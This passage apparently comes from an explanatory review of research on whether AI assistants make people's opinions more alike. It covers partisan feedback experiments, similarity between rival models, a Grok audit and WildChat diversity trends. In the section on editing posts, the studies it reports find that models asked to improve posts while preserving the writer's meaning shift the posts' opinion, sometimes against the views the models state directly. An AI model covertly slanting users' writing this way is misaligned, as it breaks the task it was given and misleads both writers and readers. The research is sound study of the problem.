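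To test this, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. On new questions that divide the parties, the copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Random variation in training may account for some of these differences, but on average they followed party lines in every run. In a smaller experiment, drawing both copies' feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement from 32% to 4%. These results show that sorting could make assistants' answers diverge, but they are not evidence that it has, because real audiences are probably less one-sided than 90 to 10 and companies can balance the feedback they use.

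### How alike rival assistants are

If rival assistants gave much the same answers, people who used different ones would still have a common source. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same question. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

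Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated questions, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored about 0.7 or more, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from answering the same question, though some similarity remains unexplained.

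People might well choose the river too, so the comparison also needs their answers. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks were substantially more alike than people's, even after controlling for response structure.

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance (one minus the similarity) between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For questions from real conversations, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

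Both of those studies used embeddings of whole answers, which may miss important differences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing. A method that matched individual sentences did better, at 0.61. Among 15 open models from 2024 to 2026, the distance between models fell by 10% when measured with whole-answer embeddings but rose by 10% when measured by sentence matching. Over the same period, each model's own answers became more alike on most of the measures that changed. The models may therefore be converging on broad themes while their specific claims diverge.

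The evidence on attitudes also suggests that models give similar but not uniform answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models answered surveys as simulated respondents, and models from the same company agreed only slightly more than models from different companies (0.77 compared with 0.73). In the Swedish study, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, and GPT differed mainly in being more neutral.

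Grok differed most clearly from the other models, especially on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 to 2, it scored 1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged about zero. Treating several brands as one shared assistant seems reasonable for many of these proposals, but not for the ones that divide Swedish voters most.

### When an AI edits or explains a post

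Some AI features change what people read even when no one asks the AI for an opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave human-written texts on 13 contested topics to nine models from five families. They asked the models to turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They then used a set of classifiers to compare the opinion in each text before and after the model's changes.

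Models from different families mostly pushed opinions in the same direction. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made the posts it improved more favourable towards every topic in one dataset except atheism. Those topics included abortion and feminism, but also Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the bias may be a general tendency towards positive writing. The edits did not always match the opinions the models gave when asked directly. The models expressed positive opinions of atheism but tended to make other people's posts about it less favourable. Testing only an assistant's stated opinions could therefore miss or misjudge its influence as an editor.

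The main analysis included only edits that left the writer on the same side, since users would probably reject edits that changed their side. The included edits would have no effect in Watts's model, because the writer's contacts would still see the same side, but they would matter in an averaging model.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited "Explain this post", a feature on X in which Grok adds context to other people's posts. They ran X's published instructions on a Grok model five times for each of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Each run produced three claims, and another model classified all 1,170.

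For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Without the third, which called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the pro-life bias was no longer statistically significant. Removing any other guideline had no comparable effect. A platform could therefore quickly change the overall slant of its answers by editing one instruction. Even with this slant, Grok didn't give everyone the same message. It supported even pro-choice posts more often than it opposed them, so readers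 on both sides saw more claims that agreed with the post than disagreed with it.

### Have users become more alike?

Qiu and colleagues searched WildChat for signs of the loop of mutual trust they had proposed between an AI and its users. This dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website over 12 months. They removed 97,809 conversations that appeared to be automated. They then had a language model list the concepts in each conversation and grouped these into a tree, from specific concepts up to broad themes. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

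Their measure, lineage diversity, is based on how far up the tree one has to go to find a group containing both of two randomly chosen concepts. If the whole tree has T entries and the smallest group containing both has G, then

D = 1 − log(average of T/G)/log T.

The score is 1 if every pair of concepts is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree with a million entries, it would be 0.5 if the smallest group containing each pair had 1,000 entries.

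Because the formula averages T/G, a few repeated concepts can have a large effect. If 1% of pairs in that tree were identical and the rest were unrelated, the score would be only 0.33. A single popular subject, such as an election, could therefore lower the score considerably even if conversations about everything else stayed just as varied. The researchers' other measures of diversity gave less consistent results.

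Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts in users' messages fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Diversity across all concepts fell for both models. If talking to a chatbot generally made people more alike, value-related diversity should have fallen for both models too. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they doubt that this explains the difference in the value-related trends.

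The researchers then tested whether the trends changed abruptly when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden break would suggest that the update was responsible. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Results for the later GPT-3.5 update varied by measure, with one suggesting greater diversity.

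A change in who was using the website could also produce such breaks, so Qiu and colleagues followed individual users among the most active 1%. They adjusted for time, language, conversation length and other factors. Updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of this analysis, but only two results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure, based on 181 users, fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

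Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary. They acknowledge that they could not rule out everything else that changed over time as an explanation, that their method for detecting breaks is vulnerable to such changes, and that they don't know why diversity fell after updates. The GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. Conversations tended to become less diverse with use among heavy users and more diverse among light users, but people who found the chatbot repetitive may have stopped using it.

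Even a clear break at an update would not establish the feedback loop. A new version has learned from more recent human data, but it may also be better at some tasks, refuse others or respond in a different style, and any of these could change what people ask about. Comparing these updates with ones that used no new human data would help separate the explanations.

The measure also tracks subjects rather than opinions. If one user argues for abortion and another argues against it, both contribute the concept "abortion", so a dispute about one subject would count as less diverse than agreement about many. The WildChat results are therefore weak evidence that users came to hold the same views.

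### Similar wording is not similar opinion

An assistant's common style is easiest to see in writing. Of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues drew from real conversations, 58% asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated stories higher when the writers had received ideas from an AI, but those stories were more similar to one another than stories written without AI. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and co-authors that reported evidence from outside the laboratory that language models influence how people speak.

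People can produce similar writing without agreeing. An opponent and a supporter of a wind farm could ask the same assistant for a letter to the council, and the two letters might have the same structure, opening and favourite adjectives. An embedding might also rate them as very similar because both are about the wind farm. Writers can also keep a sentence because it sounds good, without believing it. Conversely, two people who have both accepted the assistant's opinion could explain it in entirely different words.

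Shared wording is better evidence that people have used similar sources than that they hold similar opinions. But a person can pick up an assistant's phrases from colleagues, so unusual vocabulary does not prove that the person uses an assistant. To study opinions, researchers would need to rate which side each text takes and how strongly, preferably comparing texts the same people wrote before and after they started using an assistant.

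### What would reveal a cascade

Conversation logs cover only people who use the assistant. Even if all of these users came to share one opinion, researchers could not tell from the logs whether they had influenced one another. Researchers would need the test described earlier, in which they change the assistant's answer for a random group of users and check whether opinions shift among non-users who know them.

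Companies regularly create opportunities for such a test when they release new versions or edit instructions like the one X gave Grok. Suppose a company introduced a change to a random half of its users first. A non-user with four contacts who use the assistant would have a one in 16 chance that none of them got the change early, and the same chance that all four did. Only chance would separate these two groups of non-users, so they should not differ in age or interests.

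A difference between the groups' opinions would show that the answer was spreading from person to person. In a cascade, the change would also spread beyond the users' contacts and later reach people who know nobody with the new version.

Researchers could also learn from the withdrawal of a feature. LinkedIn recently discontinued the tool that improved users' posts, after more than two years. If the tool had shifted opinion on some subject, researchers could examine posts by people who had never used it but followed people who did, to see whether the shift faded, as the model of averaging with stubbornness predicts, or persisted.

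The necessary records are split between chatbot companies, which have the answers people received, and social networks, which have data on who is in contact with whom. Many people never post their opinions on either. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting groups of friends, surveying all of them repeatedly, and using a browser extension to change the answers that some of the assistant's users see. Qiu and colleagues propose using such an extension for experiments on users themselves.
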